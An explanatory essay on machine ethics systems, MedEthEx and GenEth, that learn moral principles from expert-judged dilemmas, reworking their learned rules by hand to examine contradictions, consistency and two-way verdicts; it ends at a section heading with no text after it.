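# Consistency checks and counterexamples in machines that learn moral principles from cases

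## How a machine can learn a moral principle from judged cases

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computer systems act, or give advice, in line with moral standards. In one approach, people with relevant expertise judge which of two actions is preferable in each of a set of example dilemmas. A learning program then searches for a general rule that reproduces their judgements, and the rule can then be applied to dilemmas that nobody has judged. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began to develop this approach in the mid-2000s, first in a medical adviser called MedEthEx and later in a more general system called GenEth. Other researchers have worked on the same problem with neural networks, rule learners that allow exceptions, systems modelled on precedent and, more recently, language models.

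A program can check a rule of this kind in ways that are hard to apply to a person's moral outlook as a whole. It can search the judgements for pairs that contradict each other, and run the rule on every case to find where its verdict differs from the judgement. The usefulness of these checks depends on what each case includes and on which of several meanings of "consistent" is used.

### Duties without a ranking

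The moral theory behind the Andersons' systems comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued that people have several obligations at once, and that no single property, such as producing the most good, makes right acts right. He listed keeping promises, making amends for past wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others, but did not claim the list was final. He called each of these a prima facie duty, meaning that a person ought to keep a promise, for example, unless the same act has another morally significant aspect that outweighs it.

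In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, you have agreed to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you know how to treat. Ross thought you should stop and help, but he did not think the greater good always outweighs a promise. If keeping your word to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, he held that you should keep it. Only a much larger difference would release you, and he gave no figure for that difference and no method for finding one. He thought some duties were generally more stringent than others, with not harming people coming before benefiting them, but for the overall verdict he wrote that there is "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion". He compared reaching that verdict to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects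 and not in others.

John Rawls later complained that a theory which leaves the weighing to intuition is "half a conception". Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, worried, more practically, that anyone could rationalise what they already wanted to do by declaring the duty on their side the weightiest, so they set out to supply a procedure for weighing duties.

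Ross left this gap deliberately and would probably have resisted attempts to fill it. He argued that whether an act is actually right depends on its whole nature, so no general description of it settles the matter. If he is correct, no rule based on a handful of features will be right in every case. The Andersons' project withstands this objection mainly because its aims are modest. It covers one type of dilemma in one domain, and Anderson and colleagues concede that the system can learn only as far as experts agree on the answers. Even within those limits, a case can have a feature that nobody thought to list.

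### Moving between cases and principles

The method comes from Rawls's early paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which proposed checking moral principles against judgements that people already trust, somewhat as logicians check the rules of good inductive reasoning. A judgement qualifies only if the judge has nothing to gain or lose by the outcome, has looked into the facts and feels sure of the answer. Other competent judges must also have decided similar cases the same way. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, since testing the principle against that verdict would be circular.

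The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same judgements. The only way to show that an explication fails is to find a qualifying judgement for which the principles yield no answer or a conflicting one. But Rawls allowed that people who see their judgement clash with an otherwise successful principle may decide, on reflection, that the judgement was mistaken.

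Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium in his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. A narrow version leaves out most of the argument and theory. According to *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a teaching handout, a person using the narrow version starts with their moral judgements, filters out the unreliable ones, proposes principles that fit the rest, and revises either the principles or the judgements where they conflict.

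The Andersons' procedure is close to that recipe. Anderson and colleagues find or create dilemmas in which duties conflict and ethicists agree on the answer, let a program abstract a principle, then test the principle on further cases and refine it. They differ from Rawls in using judgements on hypothetical cases, which he excluded, and in having a machine discover principles, for which he remarked that there are no mechanical methods. In the procedure they describe in 2006, they also mostly change the principle, rather than the judgement, when the principle and the ethicist disagree. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting judgements, so the standing objection to reflective equilibrium, that a set of judgements can be perfectly coherent and still false, applies fully here.

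### Turning a case into numbers

A program needs cases in a form it can compare. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, begin with the morally relevant features of an action, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. Each feature has a corresponding duty to reduce or increase it. They then represent an action as a list of numbers, one per duty, positive where the action satisfies the duty and negative where it violates it.

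Their example is a robot that looks after an elderly person who refuses to take medication. The robot can notify an overseer (a nurse, say) or leave the matter alone. Notifying does one degree of good by the duty to minimise harm and violates respect for autonomy by one degree, so it scores (1, −1). Not notifying scores (−1, 1). If an ethicist judges that the robot should notify, the program subtracts the scores of the rejected action from those of the preferred one:

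(1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying does better than not notifying by two degrees on harm and worse by two on autonomy, so the duty differences are (2, −2). The pair "notify, rather than not" is a positive case, meaning an ordered pair of actions in which the ethicist judged the first preferable. Swapping the actions flips the signs to (−2, 2) and gives a negative case, in which the first action was not judged preferable. The ethicist doesn't have to judge the swapped pair separately, because anyone who prefers notifying has already denied that not notifying is preferable.

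The subtraction loses information, though. Suppose the harm duty is scored −1 for causing some harm, 0 for neither causing nor preventing any, and 1 for preventing some. Going from causing harm to staying neutral then gives a difference of 1, and so does going from staying neutral to preventing harm. Anyone who agrees with Ross that not injuring people is a stricter duty than helping them would want to distinguish these two steps, which would require splitting the single harm duty into two.

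### How the learner narrows a rule

The Andersons' systems use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. Anderson and colleagues preferred it to giving each duty a fixed numerical weight because nobody knew in advance how the duties relate to one another, and they thought weights were too crude to express that relationship. Another advantage of logical rules is that people can read them.

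The program learns a rule, called the principle, that takes any two actions and returns "true" if the first is preferable to the second. The principle consists of one or more clauses joined by "or". Each clause is a set of minimum duty differences, and a case satisfies the clause if it reaches all of them. A principle covers a case when it returns "true" for that case.

In outline, the learner starts with a rule that covers every pair of actions and narrows it. Suppose each duty in the robot example is scored from −1 to 1, so the difference between two actions ranges from −2 to 2. Write *h* for the difference on harm and *a* for the difference on autonomy. The starting clause is *h* ≥ −2 and *a* ≥ −2, which every pair meets. It correctly covers the positive case (2, −2) but wrongly covers the negative case (−2, 2). Raising the minimum for *a* would exclude the positive case, where *a* is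 already at its lowest value. So the learner raises the minimum for *h* by one step, to −1, which excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one.

Now add a second, invented judgement. Another resident refuses a vitamin pill that makes no difference to harm either way. Notifying scores (0, −1), leaving the resident alone scores (0, 1), and the ethicist prefers leaving the resident alone. The positive case is (0, 2) and its swap (0, −2) is negative. The rule *h* ≥ −1 covers that swap, so the new case is a counterexample: the rule decides it wrongly. To exclude (0, −2) and still keep (2, −2), the learner has to raise the minimum for *h* to 1. That leaves (0, 2) uncovered, so it opens a second clause, again from the bottom, and raises both minimums until the two negative cases are gone. The result is

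*h* ≥ 1, or (*h* ≥ −1 and *a* ≥ −1)

| First action, compared with the second | (*h*, *a*) | Kind | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify, not notify (medication) | (2, −2) | positive | yes, by the first clause |
| Not notify, notify (medication) | (−2, 2) | negative | no |
| Not notify, notify (vitamin) | (0, 2) | positive | yes, by the second clause |
| Notify, not notify (vitamin) | (0, −2) | negative | no |

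A principle is complete if it covers every positive case in the training set, and consistent if it covers no negative case in it. This principle is both. After only two human judgements, it returns "true" for 18 of the 25 possible combinations of *h* and *a*. Anderson and Anderson intend this breadth, because they want principles to be no more specific than the training cases require, so that they give provisional answers about untested cases.

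### Cases that are alike must be judged alike

Suppose the ethicist later considers a case with the same scores as the medication case and judges that the robot should not notify. Then (2, −2) is a positive case from the first judgement and a negative case from the second, and no rule can both cover it and leave it uncovered. The two cases form a contradiction because they have the same features to the same degree but opposite judgements.

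Judging identical cases differently counts as an error because of a widely held thesis in moral philosophy, the supervenience of the moral on other facts, which says that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what he did with the money and all the consequences were the same, a second act exactly like his could not be right. In one version of the thesis, a person makes a mistake if they treat two circumstances as morally different while believing them identical in all the underlying respects.

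R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher whose 1952 work started the modern discussion, called a related idea universalizability. A moral judgement about one thing commits the speaker to the same judgement about anything exactly like it, or like it in the relevant respects. *Richard M Hare*, a profile, gives the example that if it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, it is also wrong for you to break that promise to me when the situations are the same except that we have changed places.

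Philosophers still dispute which underlying facts the moral facts depend on. A learning program faces a more mundane difficulty. Supervenience concerns situations that are alike in every relevant respect, but the program compares them only on the features somebody entered. If two cases match on harm and autonomy but were judged differently, the ethicist may have made a mistake, or one patient may have been confused and the other lucid, a difference that no feature records. A contradiction therefore shows that something needs repair, but not whether to withdraw a judgement, correct a score or add a feature.

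Judgements of different cases can also conflict. Suppose the ethicist accepts the first action at (2, −2) but rejects it at (2, −1), where it does just as well on harm and intrudes less on autonomy. This is an a fortiori conflict, in which one judgement rejects an action that has at least as much in its favour as one that the other judgement accepts. The two judgements are compatible with supervenience, since the cases are different, but no set of clauses can fit both. Clauses set only minimums, so (2, −1) meets every clause that (2, −2) meets.

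A complete and consistent principle therefore exists exactly when no negative case is at least as high on every duty as any positive case. When this condition holds, the learner can, if necessary, write a clause for each positive case, using that case's own numbers as the minimums.

### Three things called consistency

Consistency between judgements depends only on the cases, so checking it requires no principle. Ross had this kind of consistency in mind when he wrote that the theorist must compare people's moral convictions and "eliminate any contradictions they may contain".

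In the machine-learning sense, a principle is consistent with its cases if it covers no negative case in the training set. Consistency depends on that set, so one new judgement can make a consistent principle inconsistent, as the vitamin case did to *h* ≥ −1.

A principle can also contradict itself, whatever cases it came from, and the robot rule does. If one action is a degree better than another on harm and a degree worse on autonomy, the comparison is (1, −1), which the first clause covers. Swapping the actions gives (−1, 1), which the second clause covers. The rule therefore makes each action preferable to the other, which is a two-way verdict. It gives two-way verdicts on five of the 12 possible comparisons between actions with different scores. One of the five is (1, 1), where the first action is better on both duties but the rule also returns "true" for the worse one.

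Anderson and colleagues use "consistent" in both of the last two senses in one article. They first call an ethical theory consistent if it never makes the same action in the same circumstances both right and wrong, and some pages later they call a hypothesis consistent if it covers no negative case. They also use "complete" in two senses, first for a theory that tells us what to do in any dilemma and then for a hypothesis that covers all the positive examples. They point out that a program can automatically confirm, across all cases, that a principle written as logical clauses relates the duties consistently. For the robot rule, the program would test 12 pairs with no ethicist present.

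More than one rule fits the same four training cases without giving two-way verdicts, in which each of two actions is preferred to the other. One is "*h* ≥ 1, or (*h* ≥ 0 and *a* ≥ 1)", and another is "*h* ≥ 2, or (*h* ≥ −1 and *a* ≥ 1)". At (1, −1), the first favours preventing harm and the second favours respecting autonomy, and the ethicist has not said which is right.

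## MedEthEx and negative cases made by swapping actions

MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser, deals with a single kind of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson (2006), in *MedEthEx*, presented the prototype as a first step towards machines that are sensitive to ethical issues when dealing with people who need health care. In a magazine article of the same year, Anderson and colleagues gave four training cases with their scores, and the full rule the system learned from them. Readers can therefore rework the learning by hand and test the rule on comparisons its makers never tried.

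### Eighteen possible cases

The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a book by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harm, which in MedEthEx includes preventing it. Beneficence is the duty to improve the patient's life, and respect for autonomy is the duty to leave patients in control of what happens to their bodies. The book has a fourth principle, justice, which MedEthEx's developers left for later work.

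The scale runs from −2 to 2. On harm, an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, −1 for some preventable harm, 0 if harm is not at issue, 1 if it will probably prevent some harm, and 2 if it will probably prevent severe harm. Benefit is scored the same way, except that negative scores measure the benefit the patient misses. A score of −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. On autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, and 1 if not. Scores of 0 and −2 are not used for autonomy because the dilemma always involves autonomy but never goes as far as forcing treatment on anyone.

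A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment, is under no outside pressure, such as a shortage of money, and is free of inner constraints, such as pain, irrational fear or values that will probably change.

Three facts therefore determine a case: what harm the treatment would prevent (none, some or severe), how much it would improve the patient's life (not at all, somewhat or significantly), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, four of which are in the article's training set. The letters *h*, *b* and *a* stand for the duty differences on harm, benefit and autonomy.

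| Refusal | Judgement | Positive case (*h*, *b*, *a*) | Swapped (negative) case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (4, 4, −3) |
| A patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms | accept | (0, −2, 2) | (0, 2, −2) |
| A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | try again | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
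| A patient resigned to life as an outcast refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth | try again | (0, 4, −2) | (0, −4, 2) |

In the religious case, accepting scores (−2, −2, 2) and trying again scores (2, 2, −1), so subtracting the second from the first gives (−4, −4, 3). The differences on harm and benefit go up in steps of two because the treatment's effects count twice, once in favour of trying again and once against accepting.

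### Why the learner needs the swapped cases

Anderson and colleagues made the four negative cases "by simply exchanging the actions" of the positive ones. The swapped cases add no moral information, but the learner requires them. Its starting rule, in which every minimum is −4, covers all the positive cases, so without negative cases the rule would never change.

The article gives the finished rule but not the steps that led to it. A plausible route, based on its description of a learner that raises as few minimums as possible, starts with the cancer patient. The positive case (2, 2, −2) requires no change to the starting rule, but that rule also covers the swap (−2, −2, 2). Raising the minimum for harm to −1 excludes the swap, and the rule becomes *h* ≥ −1.

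The religious refusal breaks this rule twice over. The rule fails to cover the positive case (−4, −4, 3), and it does cover the swap (4, 4, −3), so it would have the doctor press a man to give up his faith. To repair it, the learner has to exclude (4, 4, −3) and keep the cancer case (2, 2, −2). The swap is higher on harm and on benefit, so only a minimum on autonomy can separate the two, and the learner sets it at −2. It then opens a new clause for the religious case, which must exclude (−2, −2, 2). Again only autonomy can do this, with a minimum of 3. The rule is now

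(*h* ≥ −1 and *a* ≥ −2), or *a* ≥ 3

The case of the patient who believed the rumours shows most clearly what swapping contributes. The positive case, (0, −2, 2), is already covered, so a learner with only positive cases would leave the rule unchanged. But the rule also covers the swap, (0, 2, −2), which implies that accepting and trying again are each preferable to the other. The learner raises the minimum for harm to 1, which excludes both the swap and the positive case. It then adds another clause, *h* ≥ −1 and *a* ≥ −1, to cover the positive case again.

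Last comes the patient with the facial growth. No clause covers his positive case, (0, 4, −2), and the newest clause covers the swap, (0, −4, 2). The learner adds a minimum of −3 for benefit to that clause and writes a fourth for the new case. The result is exactly the rule that Anderson and colleagues published:

| Clause | Minimums | Training case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy clause | *a* ≥ 3 | religious refusal |
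| Mixed clause | *h* ≥ −1, *b* ≥ −3, *a* ≥ −1 | false rumours |
| Harm clause | *h* ≥ 1, *a* ≥ −2 | denied cancer |
| Benefit clause | *b* ≥ 3, *a* ≥ −2 | facial growth |

Each clause is as loose as it can be without covering a negative case. Lowering any minimum in the table by one step would make the clause cover at least one swapped case. The swaps therefore determine every boundary of the rule, even though they carry no moral information of their own.

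### What the rule tells the health worker

When the refusal is fully autonomous, the rule always prefers accepting it, whatever the patient stands to lose. That settles nine of the 18 cases. For the other nine, the verdict depends on what the treatment would do:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No improvement in quality of life | Some improvement | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents no harm | accept | accept | try again |
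| Prevents some harm | try again | try again | try again |
| Prevents severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

Each of the 18 cases gets exactly one verdict, with 11 to accept and seven to try again. Anderson and colleagues state the rule in words: a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely. One advantage of the method is that a doctor could remember this rule and argue with it.

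However, much of the moral judgment comes before the rule is applied. Someone has to decide that the religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous and that the cancer patient's is not, and in half of the possible cases that decision determines the outcome. MedEthEx helps by asking the user a series of questions and turning the answers into scores. But suppose a patient converted last month, or refuses treatment with his family standing round the bed. People who disagree about him will mostly disagree about the autonomy score, and they can't use the principle to resolve their disagreement until they have settled that score.

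Four training cases were enough to give a rule that covers the other 14, and 12 of those 14 follow from the four judgements without any learning, so the result is less surprising than the authors find it. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which accounts for eight of the 12. In the same way, one more follows from the judgement about the patient who believed the rumours, and three from the judgements about the two patients with whom the doctor should try again. Each of the 12 scores at least as high on every duty as a case the ethicist has already accepted, so any complete set of clauses must cover it.

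The training cases do not settle the two remaining cases, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The harm clause decides both in favour of trying again, because nothing in training required the learner to add a minimum benefit to that clause. The article counts both among the positive cases that the rule covers, so the authors evidently agree with the verdicts.

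These two cases matter because Anderson and colleagues say that their principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The training set includes a patient who would lose only a small benefit, but none who would suffer only a small harm, so it contains no comparison between the two. A rule that treats harm and benefit alike also fits all four training cases. For refusals that are not fully autonomous, it adds the difference the treatment makes on harm to the difference it makes on benefit, and the answer is to try again if the total is 4 or more. The support for Ross therefore comes from the researchers' view of the two extra cases, which the learner's bias toward short clauses happened to match. That view, and the judgements behind the training cases, came from the project's ethicist and from a book on medical decisions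 by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, so agreement between the learned rule and the "correct" answers is not an independent test.

### Could weights have done the job?

Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights for the duties as too crude. Such a system would multiply each duty difference by its weight and prefer the first action if the total is above zero. They cite one of their 2005 conference papers for the claim that such weights cannot capture how the duties relate. They give no proof in the article, but the claim can be proved from their four training cases.

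Call the weights *H*, *B* and *A*. The cancer patient's case requires 2*H* + 2*B* to be greater than 2*A*, or more simply

*H* + *B* > *A*

No set of weights fits the four cases. The religious refusal requires 3*A* to be greater than 4*H* + 4*B*, which is itself greater than 4*A*. So 3*A* would have to be greater than 4*A*, which is possible only if *A* is negative, meaning that respecting a patient's autonomy counts against an action. The other two cases rule out a negative *A*. The rumours case requires *B* < *A*, and the facial growth case requires *B* > *A*/2. When *A* is negative, *A*/2 is greater than *A*, so no value of *B* satisfies both.

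The claim is therefore correct for these cases, as scored. But the proof relies heavily on one number, the score of 2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal. Accepting a doubtful refusal scores 1, so complete autonomy is worth only one extra degree. If the score of 2 were 6 instead, the autonomy difference in cases with a fully autonomous refusal would be 7 rather than 3, and weights of 11 for harm, 6 for benefit and 10 for autonomy would give the published verdict in all 18 cases. With a fully autonomous refusal, autonomy would contribute 70 points, and harm and benefit could put at most 44 + 24 = 68 against it. With a doubtful refusal, autonomy would contribute 20, which is more than a small benefit (12) but less than a small harm (22) or a large benefit (24).

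So weights can express these moral judgements, but not on this particular scale. This suggests a better argument for clauses than the one in the article. A clause depends only on whether a difference reaches a minimum, so the learner would arrive at an equivalent rule whether the autonomy difference in the religious case was 3 or 7. Nobody knows whether full autonomy is worth one degree more than partial autonomy or five, so it seems wise to use a method that does not depend on the answer.

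### One action has to win

Swapping always produces one positive and one negative case, so it assumes that exactly one of the two actions is preferable. An ethicist entering a case in MedEthEx's training program specifies which action is correct and has no way to record a tie. A tie should produce two negative cases if "preferable" means strictly better, or two positive cases if it means "at least as good".

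The same research group had already built a program that could handle ties. Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, recommends whatever produces the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be, scored from 2 down to −2, and how likely it is, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. An action with a small chance of delighting one person scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. An action with a small chance of mildly pleasing two people also scores 0.4, so Jeremy would present both as correct. The researchers reject Bentham's theory for reasons unrelated to ties, mainly that it could allow killing one person to save five.

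Two equally wrong actions cause a similar problem. Suppose a doctor could get a patient to agree to treatment either by lying about the diagnosis or by threatening to stop seeing her. An ethicist may think both are unacceptable and have no view about which is worse. The system can store only a preference between them, and a preference for the lie would look the same in the data as a preference for a good action over a bad one. MedEthEx mostly avoids this problem because a doctor can reasonably either accept a refusal or ask again, and because its creators use only cases on which they believe ethicists agree. A system for a wider range of situations would be more exposed to it.

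The Andersons' later papers partly allow for ties in a principle's verdicts, but not in its training. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) still make negative cases by swapping the actions. But they describe the starting rule, which returns "true" for every pair, as stating that all actions are equally preferable, and they expect a finished principle to sort actions into groups of equal preference. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018), a paper on a robot that uses such a principle to choose its actions, defines negative cases inconsistently. It first defines a negative case as one in which the first action is not preferable to the second, which would allow for ties, but a page later it requires the second to be preferable to the first, which would rule them out.

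### Two-way verdicts in the published rule

Swapping the actions in the four training pairs teaches the learner that only one action in each pair is preferable to the other. The procedure doesn't ensure this for other pairs, so the published rule could judge each action preferable to the other, as the invented robot rule did.

It does, and often. Each of the three duty differences can take nine values, from −4 to 4, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible triples. Anderson and colleagues draw the rule as a solid shape in this space and describe the shape as the region "assumed to contain only positive cases". They do not count what is in it, but the count is short enough to do by hand, one autonomy level at a time:

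| Autonomy difference | Possible triples | Triples for which the rule returns "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 162 | 162 |
| −1, 0, 1 or 2 | 324 | 232 |
| −2 | 81 | 46 |
| −3 or −4 | 162 | 0 |
| Total | 729 | 440 |

At the top two levels, the autonomy clause covers every triple. At each of the next four levels, the mixed clause covers 48 triples, the harm clause adds four and the benefit clause adds six, for a total of 58 per level and 232 across the four. At level −2, the harm clause covers 36 triples and the benefit clause adds ten. Below level −2, no clause applies.

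The rule never leaves a pair of actions undecided, because it never returns "false" for both a triple and its reverse, which has all three signs flipped. Each of the 289 triples that the rule rejects has a reverse that it accepts. Those reverses are among the 440 accepted triples, and the other 151 are accepted in both directions. One of them is (0, 0, 0), where two actions score the same on every duty and the rule makes each preferable to the other. The remaining 150 form 75 pairs, so the rule also makes each action preferable to the other in 75 of the 364 possible comparisons between actions with different scores, or about one in five.

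For example, a care worker could move a frail woman from her home, where she is happy and wants to stay, to a ward where she would be slightly less likely to fall. Compared with letting her stay, moving her is one degree better on harm, four degrees worse on benefit and two worse on autonomy, which gives (1, −4, −2). The harm clause covers this case, so moving her is preferable. The mixed clause and the benefit clause both cover the reverse, (−1, 4, 2), so letting her stay is also preferable.

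Other verdicts are harder to excuse. All three minimums in the mixed clause are below zero, so it covers (−1, −1, −1), a comparison in which the first action is worse than the second on every duty. The rule ranks the first action above the second in 15 triples where the first is worse on at least one duty and better on none. It also ranks the second above the first in each of these triples, so it leaves undecided comparisons that any sensible adviser would settle in favor of the second.

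The article leaves open what MedEthEx would do with a two-way verdict. It describes a decision procedure that outputs the first action if the rule ranks it above the second. A program that stopped there would choose whichever action the user had entered first. Liao and colleagues later proposed a reading that avoids this. When a principle ranks each of two actions above the other, neither counts as preferable, and the principle gives no ethical reason to choose between them. This is tolerable in the case of the woman who wants to stay at home, since the training cases don't establish how to weigh a small harm against a large loss of quality of life. But it gives the wrong answer for (−1, −1, −1), where one action is better on every duty, which is an excellent reason to choose it. A system using this reading would need an extra check to detect such cases.

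The two-way verdicts arise because the clauses are loose. They could not occur if the learner had used each positive case's own numbers as the minimums. A two-way verdict would then require a comparison at least as high on every duty as one positive case, with its reverse at least as high as another. The swap of that second case, which is a negative case, would then be at least as high as the first on every duty, so no set of clauses could have fitted the training cases. But this stricter rule returns "true" for only 241 of the 729 triples and leaves 247 with no verdict in either direction. Those 247 include two of the 18 cases the adviser was built to handle, the two where treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's life. The published rule gives the intended answer for both, but it gives contradictory verdicts on other triples.

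None of these contradictions arises for a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. In that dilemma, autonomy differences are always 2 or 3 in favour of accepting, harm and benefit differences are always even, and each of the 18 verdicts favours only one option. But the authors planned to test the same principle in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. When one option is a single degree safer than another, as in the case of the woman and the ward, the rule can rank each above the other. The automatic consistency check that Anderson and colleagues recommend for rules of this kind would have found every such pair before anyone relied on the rule, and would have shown an ethicist which comparisons to judge next.

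## GenEth's dialogue about a medication reminder

MedEthEx's developers chose its three duties and their scales before giving the program any cases. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson said they would drop both assumptions. For their next system, they would assume only that every moral dilemma involves at least one duty, and ethicists would supply the rest case by case. That system became GenEth, which its makers call a general ethical dilemma analyzer.

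A worked example in *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) returns to the eldercare robot, which can notify an overseer or leave the matter alone when a patient refuses medicine. The ethicist first enters the dilemma and its two actions. For each case, the ethicist then says which action is preferable and names a morally relevant feature that one of the actions has or lacks.

GenEth derives duties from these entries by a fixed rule. It proposes a duty to increase any feature that is present in the preferred action or absent from the rejected one, and a duty to reduce any feature that is absent from the preferred action or present in the rejected one. The ethicist confirms or refuses each proposal. A new duty starts with the smallest possible scale, from −1 to 1, and in this dialogue the two actions always get opposite scores.

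### The missed dose and the small comfort

In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, and the robot should notify. The ethicist enters harm as a feature of not notifying. Since that is the rejected action, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist agrees. Notifying scores 1 and not notifying scores −1. With *h* for the difference on harm, as before, the learner narrows its starting rule by one step:

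*h* ≥ −1

GenEth now has only a case in which notifying is right, so it prompts the ethicist for one in which notifying is wrong. The ethicist describes a medicine that would make the patient a little more comfortable, and judges that the robot should respect the patient's refusal to take it. The relevant feature is benefit, which the preferred action lacks, so GenEth follows its fixed rule and proposes a duty to minimise benefit.

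The ethicist rejects this absurd proposal, and GenEth switches to a duty to maximise benefit. GenEth guessed wrong because its rule assumes that any feature the ethicist mentions favours the preferred action. But people often start with what counts against their own verdict ("she'd be more comfortable, but..."). Anderson and Anderson treat a wrong guess as a sign that the description of the case is incomplete.

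The ethicist prefers not notifying, which now scores −1 on benefit, while notifying scores 1. GenEth doesn't accept this judgement, because benefit is the only duty in the case and the preferred action is worse on it. A wider scale would not help, because any amount of benefit counts in favour of notifying, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a feature that favours not notifying. The ethicist answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy.

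GenEth then sends the ethicist back to the first case, where notifying also goes against the patient's wishes. With *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, the two positive cases, written (*h*, *b*, *a*), are (2, 0, −2) for notifying about the harmful refusal and (0, −2, 2) for not notifying about the comfort pill. The learner produces

*h* ≥ 1, or (*h* ≥ −1 and *a* ≥ −1)

which is the rule that the medication and vitamin cases gave earlier. Benefit does not appear in it, although the second case was about benefit.

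### Considerable benefit

GenEth detects the missing duty and prompts the ethicist for a case in which the preferred action brings more benefit than the alternative. The ethicist describes a patient who doesn't want to take a medicine now, though it would make debilitating symptoms vanish. In this case, the robot should notify.

On the existing scale, notifying scores 1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The new positive case is therefore (0, 2, −2). The comfort pill has exactly the same scores and the opposite verdict, so GenEth reports a contradiction. It tells the ethicist to change one of the judgements or to find a difference between the cases. The ethicist decides that the benefit scale is too short and extends it to run from −2 to 2. Relief from debilitating symptoms now scores 2, and the new case becomes (0, 4, −2). The principle becomes

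*h* ≥ 1, or *b* ≥ 3, or (*h* ≥ −1 and *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1)

Anderson and Anderson had set out to rediscover MedEthEx's principle, and they report that GenEth's gives equivalent answers for the reminder dilemma. When autonomy scores run only from −1 to 1, the autonomy difference always lies between −2 and 2. MedEthEx's clause *a* ≥ 3 then never applies, and its minimums of *a* ≥ −2 always hold. Without that clause and those minimums, MedEthEx's rule is identical to GenEth's.

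The deleted clause, however, protected fully autonomous refusals. Anderson and Anderson say that the reminder dilemma doesn't need such a wide range for autonomy, perhaps because telling a nurse is a milder step than pressing a patient to accept treatment. Anyone who thinks the robot should keep quiet about a lucid religious refusal would have to enter that case and resolve its contradiction with the first case. The exercise's intended result was also known in advance. GenEth worked out the direction of each duty, sometimes on the second attempt, but the ethicist supplied every feature.

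### The patient who does not answer

In the last case, which is new, the medicine would again bring only a small benefit, but the patient refuses to respond at all. The ethicist judges that the robot should notify the overseer, who needs to know that the patient isn't responding. The scores give (0, 2, −2), which again contradicts the comfort-pill case.

This time the ethicist adds a feature, interaction, which is missing in the new case. GenEth infers a duty to maximise it, with notifying at 1 and not notifying at −1. With *i* for the difference on interaction, the final principle is

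*h* ≥ 1, or *i* ≥ 1, or *b* ≥ 3, or (*h* ≥ −1 and *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1 and *i* ≥ −1)

Anderson and Anderson give all the scores for the silent patient. The table fills in the others on the assumption that interaction scores 0 when the patient has answered.

| Case | Preferred action | Positive case (*h*, *b*, *a*, *i*) | Swapped (negative) case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose causes harm | notify | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (−2, 0, 2, 0) |
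| Small benefit, patient declines | do not notify | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0) |
| Considerable benefit, patient declines | notify | (0, 4, −2, 0) | (0, −4, 2, 0) |
| Small benefit, patient silent | notify | (0, 2, −2, 2) | (0, −2, 2, −2) |

The robot should notify if missing the dose would cause harm or deprive the patient of a considerable benefit, or if the patient does not respond. Otherwise it should leave the patient alone. There are 12 possible combinations of harm (some or none), benefit (three levels) and response (an answer or silence). Each gets exactly one verdict, with ten to notify and two to leave the patient alone.

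The ethicist judged four of the 12 combinations, and seven more follow from those judgements. For instance, if the robot should notify about a refusal that leads to harm, it should still notify when the patient would also lose some benefit. The only combination left open is a silent patient whose medicine would neither prevent harm nor do any good. Under the principle, the robot should notify in this case, because nothing in training required the learner to add a minimum benefit to the interaction clause. A nurse might disagree that a resident sleeping through a reminder for an optional vitamin warrants a notification.

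### What the two checks compare

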